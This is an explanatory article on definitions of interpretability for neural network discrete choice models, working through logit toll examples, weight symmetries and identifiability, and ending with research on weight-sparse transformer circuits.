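# What makes a neural network model interpretable: three definitions and where each falls short

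## Choice models, neural networks and the three definitions

A discrete choice model is a statistical model of how people pick one option from a short list, such as car, bus or train for the trip to work. Transport planners and market researchers fit these models to records of past choices and use them to forecast what people would do under other conditions. Traditional choice models are formulas that researchers write by hand. Salvadé and Hillel (2026) note in *A unified interpretable choice modelling framework with non-linear utility functions* that these models have been the standard tool for more than fifty years. Since the 1990s, researchers have also trained neural networks on the same kind of data. The networks often predict choices better but have long been criticized as not interpretable.

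How seriously to take that complaint depends on what "interpretable" means, and choice modellers have used three definitions. The first is that each of the model's weights has a meaning. The second is that the model's form comes from theory and not from data. The third applies to models that combine a formula with a network, and requires that fitting the model recover the true values of the formula's parameters. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, compared the three and judged each a poor guide to whether a planner can use a model.

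### The logit formula and a toll

Choice modellers assume that every option has a utility, a score for how attractive it is to the person choosing. One part of the score, written V, is a formula in things the modeller can observe, such as cost and travel time. The other part is a random term that stands for everything the modeller cannot observe. The person picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve close to the normal one), the probability of choosing option i is

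P(i) = exp(V_i) / [exp(V_1) + exp(V_2) + … + exp(V_J)]

where J is the number of options. This is the logit formula, and a model that uses it is a logit model. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Take drivers who can choose between two routes to work, with the utility

V = −0.2 × cost − 0.05 × time

where cost is in dollars and time in minutes. The numbers −0.2 and −0.05 are coefficients: each extra dollar lowers the utility of a route by 0.2, and each extra minute lowers it by 0.05. Suppose both routes cost $5 and take 30 minutes. Each then has a utility of −2.5, and the drivers split evenly. Now the city puts a $2 toll on one route. The utility of that route falls to −2.9, and its share falls from 50% to exp(−2.9) / [exp(−2.9) + exp(−2.5)], which is about 40%. The result would be the same for two routes that both cost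 $10 and take an hour, because only the gap of 0.4 between the utilities matters. Adding the same amount to the utility of every option leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Planners use the coefficients to calculate two quantities, the value of time and elasticity. The value of time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. Here it is 0.05 / 0.2 = $0.25 a minute, or $15 an hour, which is the most a driver with these coefficients would pay to save that much time. Elasticity is the percentage change in a choice probability P when an input rises by one per cent. In a logit model with a linear utility, it equals the coefficient times the input times (1 − P). For a $5 route with a 50% share, the cost elasticity is −0.2 × 5 × 0.5 = −0.5, so a one per cent rise in cost lowers the probability of choosing that route by half a per cent.

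A coefficient therefore measures an effect on utility, and its effect on behaviour also depends on how popular the option already is. The probability P changes at a rate of coefficient × P × (1 − P) per unit of the input. An extra dollar lowers a route's share by about five percentage points when the share is 50%, but by less than two when it is 90%. These formulas appear in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, an online chapter of Koppelman and Bhat's *A Self Instructing Course in Mode Choice Modeling* (2006), written for the US Federal Transit Administration. The chapter also includes the rule that modellers should reject any specification that produces a positive coefficient for travel time or cost, since people do not prefer slower and more expensive trips.

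The modeller writes the specification, and a computer searches for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. The choices may be trips people made or answers to hypothetical questions. In a 1997–98 survey, researchers questioned 441 rail travellers and 750 car drivers in Switzerland about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train that would run at up to 500 km/h. According to EPFL's data description, *Swissmetro* (2017), respondents were given the time and cost of each option and made nine hypothetical choices among the ordinary train, the Swissmetro and, for car owners, the car.

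Bierlaire, Axhausen and Abay (2001), in *The acceptance of modal innovation*, fitted a logit model to 7,823 choices by business travellers and commuters from this survey project. They estimated coefficients of −0.0104 per franc and −0.0126 per minute, which implies a value of time of 1.21 francs a minute, or about 73 francs an hour. They considered that high but plausible for long trips by fairly wealthy people. When they switched to a nested logit model, which allows some options to be closer substitutes than others, both coefficients shrank by about half, but the value of time fell only to 1.15 francs a minute. The ratio of two coefficients is much steadier than either coefficient alone, because utility has no natural unit and the size of each coefficient depends on the scale of the model.

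### What-if questions

A what-if question is about what would happen if someone deliberately changed an input, or what would have happened without the change. An example is "How many drivers would leave this route if we charged $2?" Han and colleagues give the examples of a toll increase and a new subway line, and in both cases they ask how a specific market segment would respond.

The toll example shows why planners need answers for particular groups. Suppose half the drivers have a cost coefficient of −0.1 and the other half −0.3, with a time coefficient of −0.05 for everyone. The first half value their time at $30 an hour and the second half at $10. After the $2 toll, 45% of the first group take the tolled route, against 35% of the second. The average is still about 40%, so a forecast of total traffic would hardly differ from the earlier one. But the toll has driven away nearly three times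 as many people from the group with the low value of time. A city considering a discount for some drivers needs these separate figures, which modellers call disaggregate.

Swiss transport planning works this way. Weis and colleagues describe a 2015 survey of hypothetical choices that supplied parameters, which vary by trip purpose and target group, for regional and national models. The forecasts that inform transport policy use these models. The survey has continued, and Schmid, Ruyssen and colleagues (2026) report that the 2025 round produced 93,935 choice observations.

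### Neural networks, and the logit model as one of them

A neural network computes its outputs from its inputs through layers of simple units. The networks in this debate are mostly feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass in one direction only, from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice for that function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For two inputs and one hidden layer of H units, the utility of a route could be

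V = b + w_1 × h_1 + … + w_H × h_H, with h_k = ReLU(a_k × cost + c_k × time + d_k)

The numbers a, b, c, d and w (including the constants) are the weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the network gives higher probabilities to the choices people made.

ReLU allows the network to depart from a straight line. Without it, the output would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is just another linear formula. For example, a network might have a single hidden unit, ReLU(cost − 5), with a weight of −0.2 from that unit to the output. The two routes take equally long, so time can be ignored. At a cost of $5 the unit yields 0, and at $7 it yields 2, which makes the utility −0.4. The $2 toll therefore cuts the route's share to 40%, as it does under the hand-written formula. If the city instead lowers the cost of one route from $5 to $3, the hidden unit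 still yields 0, so the shares stay at 50% under the network, whereas under the formula the cheaper route's share rises to 60%.

If no route in the data cost less than $5, these two models would fit the data equally well but make different predictions about the discount. Han and colleagues likewise see the main difficulty as the fact that many networks may fit the data equally well, but not all of them give a reasonable account of behaviour.

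Without its hidden layer, the network becomes a logit model. Each input goes straight to the output with one weight, and the output is a linear utility. A network that chooses among categories usually ends with the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities and is the same as the logit formula. *Let Me Not Lie* (Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi, December 2018) works this out in detail. Its network has a single layer with one weight for cost and one for time, and it applies the same two weights to the car, the train and every other alternative. The weights have to be shared because, in an ordinary fully connected layer, the cost of the car could also enter the utility of the train with its own weight. With shared weights, each term used to describe the network corresponds to one used to describe the logit model.

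| In a logit model | In a network with no hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Coefficient | Weight |
| Constant for an option | Bias (the added constant) |
| Utility | Output before softmax |
| Logit formula | Softmax |
| Maximising the likelihood of the observed choices | Minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss |

*Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning* (2020 revision) credits Bentz and Merunka with writing the logit model as a neural network in 2000, using a different architecture from the paper's. A logit model is therefore a small neural network in which every weight is a coefficient that a planner can read. The complaint that neural networks are hard to interpret applies to those with hidden layers.

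### The three definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that machine learning researchers routinely called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the term had "no formal technical meaning". He distinguished two ideas that were often both called interpretability. Transparency concerns how a model works, and may apply to the whole model, its individual parts or the training procedure. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else a person can learn from a model after training, whether or not its workings are clear. Lipton also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not.

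Han and colleagues also observed that the word "interpretable" was popular in the literature on choice but had no clear definition, and they sorted its uses.

The first definition, which Han and colleagues call parameter-level interpretability, requires each weight to have a meaning. The coefficients of a logit model meet it because each gives the effect of one input on utility. The weights of a neural network do not, and Han and colleagues cite two 1996 papers on this point, one by Agrawal and Schorling and one by Shmueli and co-authors. Most choice modellers interpret their results by reading individual parameters. *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018), which compares logit and machine-learning models, uses the sign, size and statistical significance of a logit model's coefficients to explain how and why the model works.

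The second definition concerns where the model's specification comes from. When researchers write a choice model by hand, its formula expresses their theory of how inputs lead to choices. A neural network learns the relationship from data. Han and colleagues add that even a network that reproduced the true function exactly would not provide a theory of why the inputs lead to those choices. They describe this as another strict definition but do not name anyone who held it.

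Definition three comes from Sifringer and colleagues and belongs to the hybrid model they proposed. In that model the utility is a sum of two components. The interpretable component is a hand-written formula, and the learned component is the output of a neural network that takes other inputs. For the toll example this might look like

V = −0.2 × cost − 0.05 × time + r(age, income, luggage)

where r stands for the network. Sifringer and colleagues defined interpretability as "the ability of the model to recover the true parameters' values" in the interpretable component, here −0.2 and −0.05. They needed something they could measure. Predictive power has an obvious yardstick in the likelihood, they wrote, while interpretability is harder to assess. Their definition allows a direct test on artificial data, where the experimenter has set the true values and can compare them with the estimates.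 On real data the true values are unknown.

Han and colleagues say that a neural network is not interpretable by either of the first two definitions, and that neither definition is a meaningful measure of "model usability". They give no argument for this, but the toll example provides one. Suppose a modeller obtains a cost coefficient of +0.2. The model satisfies both definitions, because the coefficient has a plain meaning and the utility formula came from theory. But a planner would reject the model because it predicts that a $2 toll would raise the route's share from 50% to 60%.

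They give two reasons for rejecting the definition of Sifringer and colleagues. First, the learned component remains a black box and can still give uninterpretable answers to what-if questions. If the modeller has put the interval between trains into the network, for instance, a forecast for more frequent trains depends on the network and may be wrong even if the coefficients for cost and time are accurate. Second, the modeller decides subjectively which inputs go into which component.

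Han and colleagues also discuss a fourth, more popular view, that a model is interpretable if one can compute quantities such as elasticities and values of time from it. They found this too weak, because a network can yield absurd values, and proposed a stricter version that requires credible values at the disaggregate level.

The three-part list and the verdict on it come from the February 2020 version of the paper, which was later published in Transportation Research Part B under a new title, as Han, Pereira and colleagues (2022), *A neural-embedded discrete choice model*. In the authors' manuscript of July 2022, which carries the new title, the section on interpretability uses Lipton's division instead of the three definitions. It gives the view that network parameters have no direct behavioural meaning as an example of transparency, and presents the definition of Sifringer and colleagues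 as a similar idea. It omits the definition by origin of the specification and the sentence about usability. The authors kept their demand for credible disaggregate answers, so their position on what planners need did not change.

The definitions remain in use. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) contains the familiar objection that machine-learning models of travel choice "offer no behavioral parameters", which is a failure under definition one. Salvadé and Hillel write that the advantages of traditional choice models, including interpretable parameters, depend largely on a linear utility that the modeller must specify. They apply a different test to their own models: whether the complete utility function is known over the whole range of the inputs, though data may determine its shape. They note that a neural network could replace their method, which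 builds each curve from many small decision trees, but would not provide a utility function in closed form.

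## Definition one: each weight has a meaning

A model meets the first definition if you can say what every number in it stands for. Lipton calls the general version of this requirement decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He points out that the inputs must make sense on their own, which disqualifies some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs.

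The logit model of the two routes meets this definition. Its cost coefficient of −0.2 means that an extra dollar lowers a route's utility by 0.2, whether the route costs $5 or $50 and whether the trip is short or long, because cost appears in only one term. Observed choices can also determine the value. If the coefficient were −0.3, the model would predict that a $2 toll leaves 35% of drivers on the route instead of 40%, and a traffic count could distinguish the two values.

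### Why a single network weight has no meaning

Han and colleagues published the weights of a small network with seven hidden ReLU units, so one can try the test on it. They generated artificial choices from a formula in which the time coefficient depends on a person's income, full-time employment and flexible working hours, and trained the network to produce that coefficient from the three characteristics. In the formula, an extra unit of income changes the time coefficient by −0.5 for people with neither a full-time job nor flexible hours.

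In the network, income has a separate weight for each hidden unit, and none of these weights can be interpreted without the weight from that unit to the output. Two of the income weights are almost the same, 0.80 and 0.81, but their hidden units have output weights of −0.36 and −0.19, respectively. When both units are active, increasing income by 1 changes the output by −0.29 through the first unit and by −0.16 through the second.

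It also matters whether the unit is active at all. A ReLU unit yields zero whenever its weighted sum is negative, and its incoming weights then have no effect on the output. The sign of the sum depends on all the weights into the unit and on all the inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, an extra dollar changes the utility by

sum of (weight from cost to the unit) × (weight from the unit to the output), over all active units

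as long as no unit switches on or off along the way. In the logit model this sum has a single term, the cost coefficient, which is the same for everyone.

One problem is that a reader has to look at many weights together. Another is that the weights can change in two simple ways while the function stays exactly the same.

One way to change the weights without changing the predictions is to reorder the hidden units. The output is a sum of the units' contributions, and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so two units can be swapped along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. Seven units have 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 possible orders. "The weight from income to unit 4" is therefore an arbitrary label, because the same unit could be anywhere in the list.

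The other is to rescale a unit. Multiplying a number by a positive factor s does not change its sign, so ReLU(s × z) = s × ReLU(z). If someone multiplies all the weights into a unit by s, including the constant, and divides its outgoing weight w by s, the factor cancels:

(w / s) × ReLU(s × z) = (w / s) × s × ReLU(z) = w × ReLU(z)

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that each hidden unit has its own independent factor. The seven-unit network therefore has seven factors, each of which can take any positive value without changing the network's predictions.

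Here are two networks for the utility of a route. Each has two hidden ReLU units and no constant at the output.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: weight on cost | 1 | 10 |
| Unit 1: weight on time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unit 1: constant | −10 | −40 |
| Unit 1: weight to output | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Unit 2: weight on cost | 2 | 0.1 |
| Unit 2: weight on time | 0 | 0.05 |
| Unit 2: constant | −8 | −1 |
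| Unit 2: weight to output | −0.05 | −1 |

The two columns differ in every row. For a route that costs $5 and takes 30 minutes, network A's units output 5 + 15 − 10 = 10 and 10 − 8 = 2, so the utility is −0.1 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = −1.1. Network B's units output 50 − 40 = 10 and 0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 1, so the utility is −0.01 × 10 − 1 × 1 = −1.1. After a $2 toll, both networks give −1.5. They agree for every cost and time because network B is network A with the units swapped, one scaled up by a factor of 5 and the other down by a factor of 10.

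Adding 1 to the cost weight of unit 1 lowers the utility of the $5 route by 0.5 in network A and by 0.05 in network B. For a $3 route, utility falls by 0.3 in network A and does not change in network B, where the unit is inactive.

Rescaling does not work with S-shaped activation functions such as tanh, but reordering does. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), also describes a sign flip for tanh. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit leaves the network's output unchanged, so even the sign of a weight is arbitrary. Combined with reordering, this gives a tanh network with seven units 2^7 × 5,040 = 645,120 equivalent sets of weights.

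The function a network computes also doesn't always determine how many layers the network has. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one hidden layer, and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)), which has two. Both equal 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of weights in which reordering and rescaling are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. The function's degrees of freedom, meaning the number of independent ways it can vary, equal the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Networks A and B have nine weights, counting the output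 constant of zero, and two hidden units, so their function has seven degrees of freedom.

Petzka and co-authors showed in 2020 that reordering and rescaling account for all the redundancy of nearly every network with one hidden layer, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026). Deeper networks can have more redundancy, and so can networks whose inputs are never negative, such as costs or travel times. With such inputs, some units may never switch off, so they just compute linear formulas. The weights of two such units can then change together without changing the units' total contribution.

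A modeller can remove the freedom to reorder and rescale by adopting a convention, such as scaling every unit until its outgoing weight is 1 or −1 and then sorting the units. Networks A and B both become

V = −ReLU(0.1 × cost + 0.05 × time − 1) − ReLU(0.1 × cost − 0.4)

Each weight now has a definite value, but not the kind of meaning a coefficient has. The first 0.1 is the whole effect of an extra dollar on a 30-minute route that costs less than $4, and half the effect on a more expensive one. A patient reader can work this out for two units, but networks for choice analysis are usually much larger.

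Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, give three reasons why interpreting individual weights is nearly impossible. A simple network can have tens of thousands of weights, different weights can produce the same choice probabilities, and earlier studies had found meaning in whole layers rather than single units. They call interpreting individual weights "vacuous" for the second reason. Large numbers of weights are a problem for other models too. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs could be less transparent than a compact network. Weights in a neural network usually can't be interpreted individually, but some researchers train networks in ways that give each weight a meaning.

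### Unreadable weights and unknown functions

Networks A and B fail the test, yet anyone with either column of the table can calculate the utility of a route at any cost and travel time. In both networks, for a 30-minute route that costs more than $4, an extra dollar lowers the utility by 0.2 and an extra minute lowers it by 0.05, exactly as in the hand-written formula. The value of time is again $15 an hour, and the $2 toll again leaves 40% of drivers on the route. Below $4, an extra dollar lowers the utility by only half as much in both networks, so the value of time doubles to $30 an hour.

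Reordering and rescaling change only how the function is written, so failing definition one for this reason doesn't show whether a model's function is known. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the choice probabilities as a function of the inputs, from which they could compute elasticities and values of time without interpreting any weight.

A separate but similar-sounding problem is that models that fit the data equally well may compute different functions, like the formula and the one-unit network that differed on the discount. Zhao and colleagues distinguish mathematically between changes to the weights that preserve the output for all possible inputs and changes that preserve it for a given set of data "without guaranteeing invariance on other data".

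A planner can ignore the first kind of change but not the second, and can't tell them apart by glancing at the weights. According to *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights end up with very different weights but similar functions. To find out whether two networks disagree, the planner has to compare their predictions, including those for tolls that nobody has yet charged.

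### Non-identifiability and the ability to learn

Statisticians usually want a model's parameters to be identified, meaning that enough data would determine a single value for each. A neural network's weights are not identified. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) proves two theorems that connect this apparent defect with an advantage.

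They considered models that predict a number Y from inputs X, with squared error as the measure of fit. They worked at the population level, assuming unlimited data and the best possible parameters. A model that ignores X does best by always predicting the average of Y, which gives an error equal to the variance of Y. A useful relationship exists if the average of Y varies with X, or equivalently, if E[Var(Y | X)] < Var(Y).

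Their theorem about networks states that whenever such a relationship exists, the best network of a given size has a smaller error than the constant prediction. The theorem requires Y to have finite variance and the network to have at least one hidden layer and a linear output. If the activation function is S-shaped, X must also have a probability density. With ReLU, X can have any distribution, but the last hidden layer must have at least two units.

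The proof starts from the fact that if X carries information about the average of Y, some straight cut through the input space separates two groups with different averages of Y. A network can approximate, as closely as desired, a step function with any chosen value on each side of that cut. Predicting each group's own average is better than predicting one average for all inputs.

The companion theorem concerns smooth models with a fixed number of parameters, d, that can also produce a constant prediction. Chatterjee and Sudijono made four assumptions:

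- At the parameters that give the constant prediction, a small move in any direction changes the output to first order.
- Any parameters that give nearly the same prediction are close to those parameters.
- The second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters stay within bounds near that point.
- The inputs take more than d + 1 different values.

Under these conditions, there is always some relationship that the model misses completely. In such a relationship, Y depends only on X, but the model's best fit is a constant.

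Their example compares logistic regression, which is the logit model for two options, with a network that has one S-shaped hidden unit:

- logistic regression: S(α + β × x)
- network: γ + δ × S(α + β × x)

where S(z) = exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)). Suppose that x follows a bell curve around zero, and that the probability of choosing a taxi is slightly higher for people at both extremes of x. The logistic curve must either rise or fall, and the best it can do is to stay flat at one half. The network's curve cannot go both down and up either, but it can take a small step up near one end and so capture one side of the pattern. Logistic regression cannot take a small step, because its curve always runs from 0 to 1 unless it is flat. The price of the network's flexibility is that its parameters are no longer identified. When δ is zero, the output is γ whatever the values of α and β.

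The theorems guarantee only that a network can improve on the constant prediction, perhaps by very little. They do not cover small samples, and choice modellers normally maximise a likelihood rather than minimise squared error. Chatterjee and Sudijono also did not address whether training would find the right weights.

A lack of identification is also not enough to make a model flexible. If we replace β in the logistic regression with β_1 + β_2, the data can no longer determine β_1 or β_2, but the model still produces the same curves and misses the taxi pattern. The one-unit network has no units to reorder, and its activation function does not allow rescaling, so its advantage cannot come from the redundancies in networks A and B.

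The theorems show that insisting on identified parameters limits the relationships a model can capture. A modeller who suspected the taxi pattern could capture it by adding a squared term to the formula. But Chatterjee and Sudijono proved that linear regression on any fixed list of such terms would miss some other relationship, provided that no term duplicates the others and the inputs take enough different values.

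### What a readable coefficient is good for

It is still useful for each weight to have a meaning, because such weights are easy to check. Koppelman and Bhat's rule against positive time and cost coefficients takes seconds to apply because it only requires looking at the sign of each coefficient. Checking whether a value of time is plausible, as Bierlaire and colleagues did, takes one division. A network's function allows similar checks, but they require running the model on many combinations of inputs.

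Standard statistical tools also apply to a coefficient. A planner can test whether cost affects drivers by testing whether one coefficient is zero, and the standard error shows how precisely the data determine that coefficient. But the weight on cost in unit 1 is 1 in network A and 10 in network B, so a planner would learn nothing about drivers from a confidence interval around either number.

People without statistical training can argue about coefficients too. Lipton describes a model that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to prioritize care, patients with asthma would have received less. A doctor who saw a negative coefficient next to "asthma" could object at once.

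### How the size of the random term affects logit coefficients

The logit model does not pass the test as fully as it seems to, because its estimated coefficients depend on the size of the random term. If V and the random term both doubled, every driver would still make the same choice, so modellers cannot infer the size of the random term from choices. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire shows this by multiplying every V in the logit formula by a scale parameter μ, which is larger when the random term varies less. Modellers can estimate only the product of μ and each coefficient, so they usually set μ to 1, but Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though it cannot be identified from the data. The reported cost coefficient is therefore the effect of a dollar relative to the typical size of everything the model leaves out.

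Suppose drivers in a second city have the same tastes for money and time as those in the first, but the effects of habit, weather and other unobserved factors vary twice as much. The estimated coefficients on cost and time would be −0.1 and −0.025 instead of −0.2 and −0.05. An analyst who compared the cost coefficients might wrongly conclude that drivers in the second city care half as much about money. The value of time is $15 an hour in both cities because the scale cancels out of the ratio of the two coefficients. The toll has a weaker effect in the second city, where it leaves 45% of drivers on the route, but only because the unobserved factors vary more.

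The same thing happens between individuals, because people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have smaller coefficients on everything inside it (Hess and Train, 2017). *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, uses two choice experiments to show that when the model allows for such differences in scale, the reported parameters vary with arbitrary normalisation decisions. It also gives examples of papers whose authors overlooked this.

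Even within one city, the coefficient depends on which other inputs the modeller includes. Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, shows this with artificial data in which intelligence and sex both affect whether a student goes to university but are unrelated to each other. Leaving out sex would not change the expected coefficient of intelligence in a linear regression, but in the logistic regression the coefficient is 0.80 without sex and 0.99 with it.

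The explanation is again the random term. When the modeller leaves out an input, its effect becomes part of the random term, which then varies more. Logistic regression always assumes the same variance for that term, about 3.29, so the coefficients shrink to compensate. If the true coefficient is β and the omitted input has a coefficient γ and a variance v, the estimate is roughly

β × √3.29 / √(3.29 + γ² × v)

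Mood checked this in 1,000 simulated data sets of 10,000 observations each, with a true coefficient of 1 and an omitted input with a variance of 1. The average estimate was 0.95 when γ was 0.5, 0.84 when γ was 1 and 0.61 when γ was 2. The formula gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67, so the estimates shrank somewhat more than it predicts. Mood considers neither coefficient wrong. The smaller one describes how the share of students who go to university changes with intelligence in the whole population, and the larger one describes how it changes among students of the same sex. *Log Odds and Ends* likewise concludes that odds ratios, which are exponentials of logit coefficients, have to be read as conditional on the data and the model.

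A weight can even change sign if the model omits a related input. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, which may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

A coefficient can also change meaning when the modeller adds a product of inputs already in the formula. In one of the logit models Han and colleagues fitted to their artificial data, the effect of full-time work on the time coefficient was −0.115. When they added a term for full-time work combined with income, the effect became −0.065. The first number is roughly the average difference between full-time workers and everyone else, while the second is the difference for a person with no income.

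Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to Mood that analysts can often read the coefficients in the usual way. Mood agrees that when unrelated inputs are omitted, analysts can still tell the direction of an effect and which input in a model has the largest effect. The value of time is also fairly safe, since it compares two coefficients from the same model. But omitted inputs can distort comparisons of cost coefficients between two cities, or before and after adding an input.

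## Networks whose individual weights can be read

Han and colleagues described what each unit of their seven-unit network does, although they had written earlier in the same paper that the individual weights of a neural network "do not carry specific meanings". They fixed the cost coefficient at −1, so the time coefficient the network produces, with its sign reversed, is the person's value of time in dollars per minute.

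### Reading the seven-unit network

Han and colleagues used more than the weights to interpret the network. They created four hypothetical types of people, with or without a full-time job and with or without flexible hours, and varied their income from $0 to $60 an hour. They plotted how strongly each hidden unit responded, then used the weight from that unit to the output to tell whether the response raises or lowers the value of time.

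Units 4 and 5 respond more strongly as income rises and when a person has no flexible hours. Their output weights are negative, so they make the time coefficient more negative and raise the value of time. Unit 3 responds to full-time work. Units 1, 2 and 7 represent interactions, in which the effect of one characteristic depends on another. Unit 6 is dead because all its weights are zero.

Anyone can check these labels against the printed numbers. For a person who earns $30 an hour and has neither flexible hours nor a full-time job, the time coefficient is −0.346 in the network and −0.35 in the formula that generated the data. Both correspond to a value of time of about $21 an hour. With a full-time job, the coefficients are −0.549 and −0.55, or about $33 an hour. The table shows how much each unit contributes to the effect of having a full-time job.

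| Unit | Label from Han and colleagues | Change in the time coefficient from a full-time job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income with full-time work | +0.068 |
| 2 | Income with no flexible hours | +0.014 |
| 3 | Full-time work | −0.169 |
| 4 | Income; no flexible hours | +0.081 |
| 5 | Income; no flexible hours | +0.062 |
| 6 | Dead | 0 |
| 7 | No full-time job with no flexible hours | −0.259 |
| Total | | −0.203 (formula: −0.2) |

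Unit 3 is labelled "full-time", but unit 7 contributes more to the effect of full-time work on the coefficient. Unit 7 has a positive output weight and is active for people without a full-time job, so having a full-time job switches it off, which lowers the coefficient. The changes in four other units raise it. The label on unit 3 fairly describes when that unit responds, but it does not give the overall effect of full-time work.

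Unit 1 is easier to read. Its income weight times its output weight is −0.4257 × 0.462 = −0.197. In the formula, full-time work changes the effect of income by −0.2, and unit 1 supplies nearly all of that change in the network. The product of the two weights can therefore be interpreted here, even though neither weight can be interpreted alone.

Han and colleagues misread unit 3 of the network they had trained. They wrote that it lowers the value of time because its output weight is negative. But a more negative time coefficient means a higher value of time, as they correctly say about units 4 and 5. They also knew the formula they were looking for, which a planner with real data would not.

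### Language models with mostly zero weights

This kind of arithmetic is manageable because the network has only six working units and three inputs. A language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, has millions or billions of weights. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary hidden units with layers of attention heads. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In a normal, or dense, transformer, almost no weight is exactly zero, so each unit has hundreds or thousands of connections.

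In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the connections easier to follow by removing most of them. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other units. A description of its connections also stays true if someone reorders the units.

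Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the model, called a circuit, that performs each of 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark (single or double) that opened it. They gave every node (a hidden unit, or a point where a layer takes in or puts out a number) an on/off switch. An optimiser set the switches to keep both task errors and circuit size small. Nodes that were off stayed at their average value over the training text. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the correct token.

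Sparse models had circuits roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well overall. The circuits were also necessary, because switching off only the circuit made performance on the task collapse.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, and a person can state the role of every connection. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark. A second unit is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark, then copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model produces.

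Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One channel is active at every opening bracket, and an attention head averages its activation over the text so far. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets. Gao and colleagues read the weights and predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the extra tokens dilute the average. The complete model did fail on them, and so did dense models of similar ability.

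Some circuits were less clear. The researchers picked three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day of a researcher's work. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to find for someone who didn't know the task in advance.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger sparse models can improve both, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the leading models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, reports that it is still difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

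Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges", simple functions that translate the values inside one model into values inside the other at each layer. In one test, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They then set the sparse model's channel for quotation-mark type to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of producing a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. They hand-picked both cases, used a four-layer model, and call the results preliminary.

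### Whether the circuits are real

A small circuit that performs a task may not work the way the model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks.

Drori then tried the same search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about ten nodes. There was no reason to expect the original model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

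Circuits for real tasks had problems too. Some nodes responded to different words in the circuit than in the full model. For prompts with two names, Drori searched for circuits using only examples with a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the wrong name. Many circuits did this and failed when both people were of the same sex, although the original model answered 81% of those prompts correctly. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. The search replaced removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits.

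### One weight at a time

A weight that helps the model close quotation marks in one text may do something else in another, so a circuit for one task cannot show everything the weight does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested single weights across ordinary text without choosing a task first.

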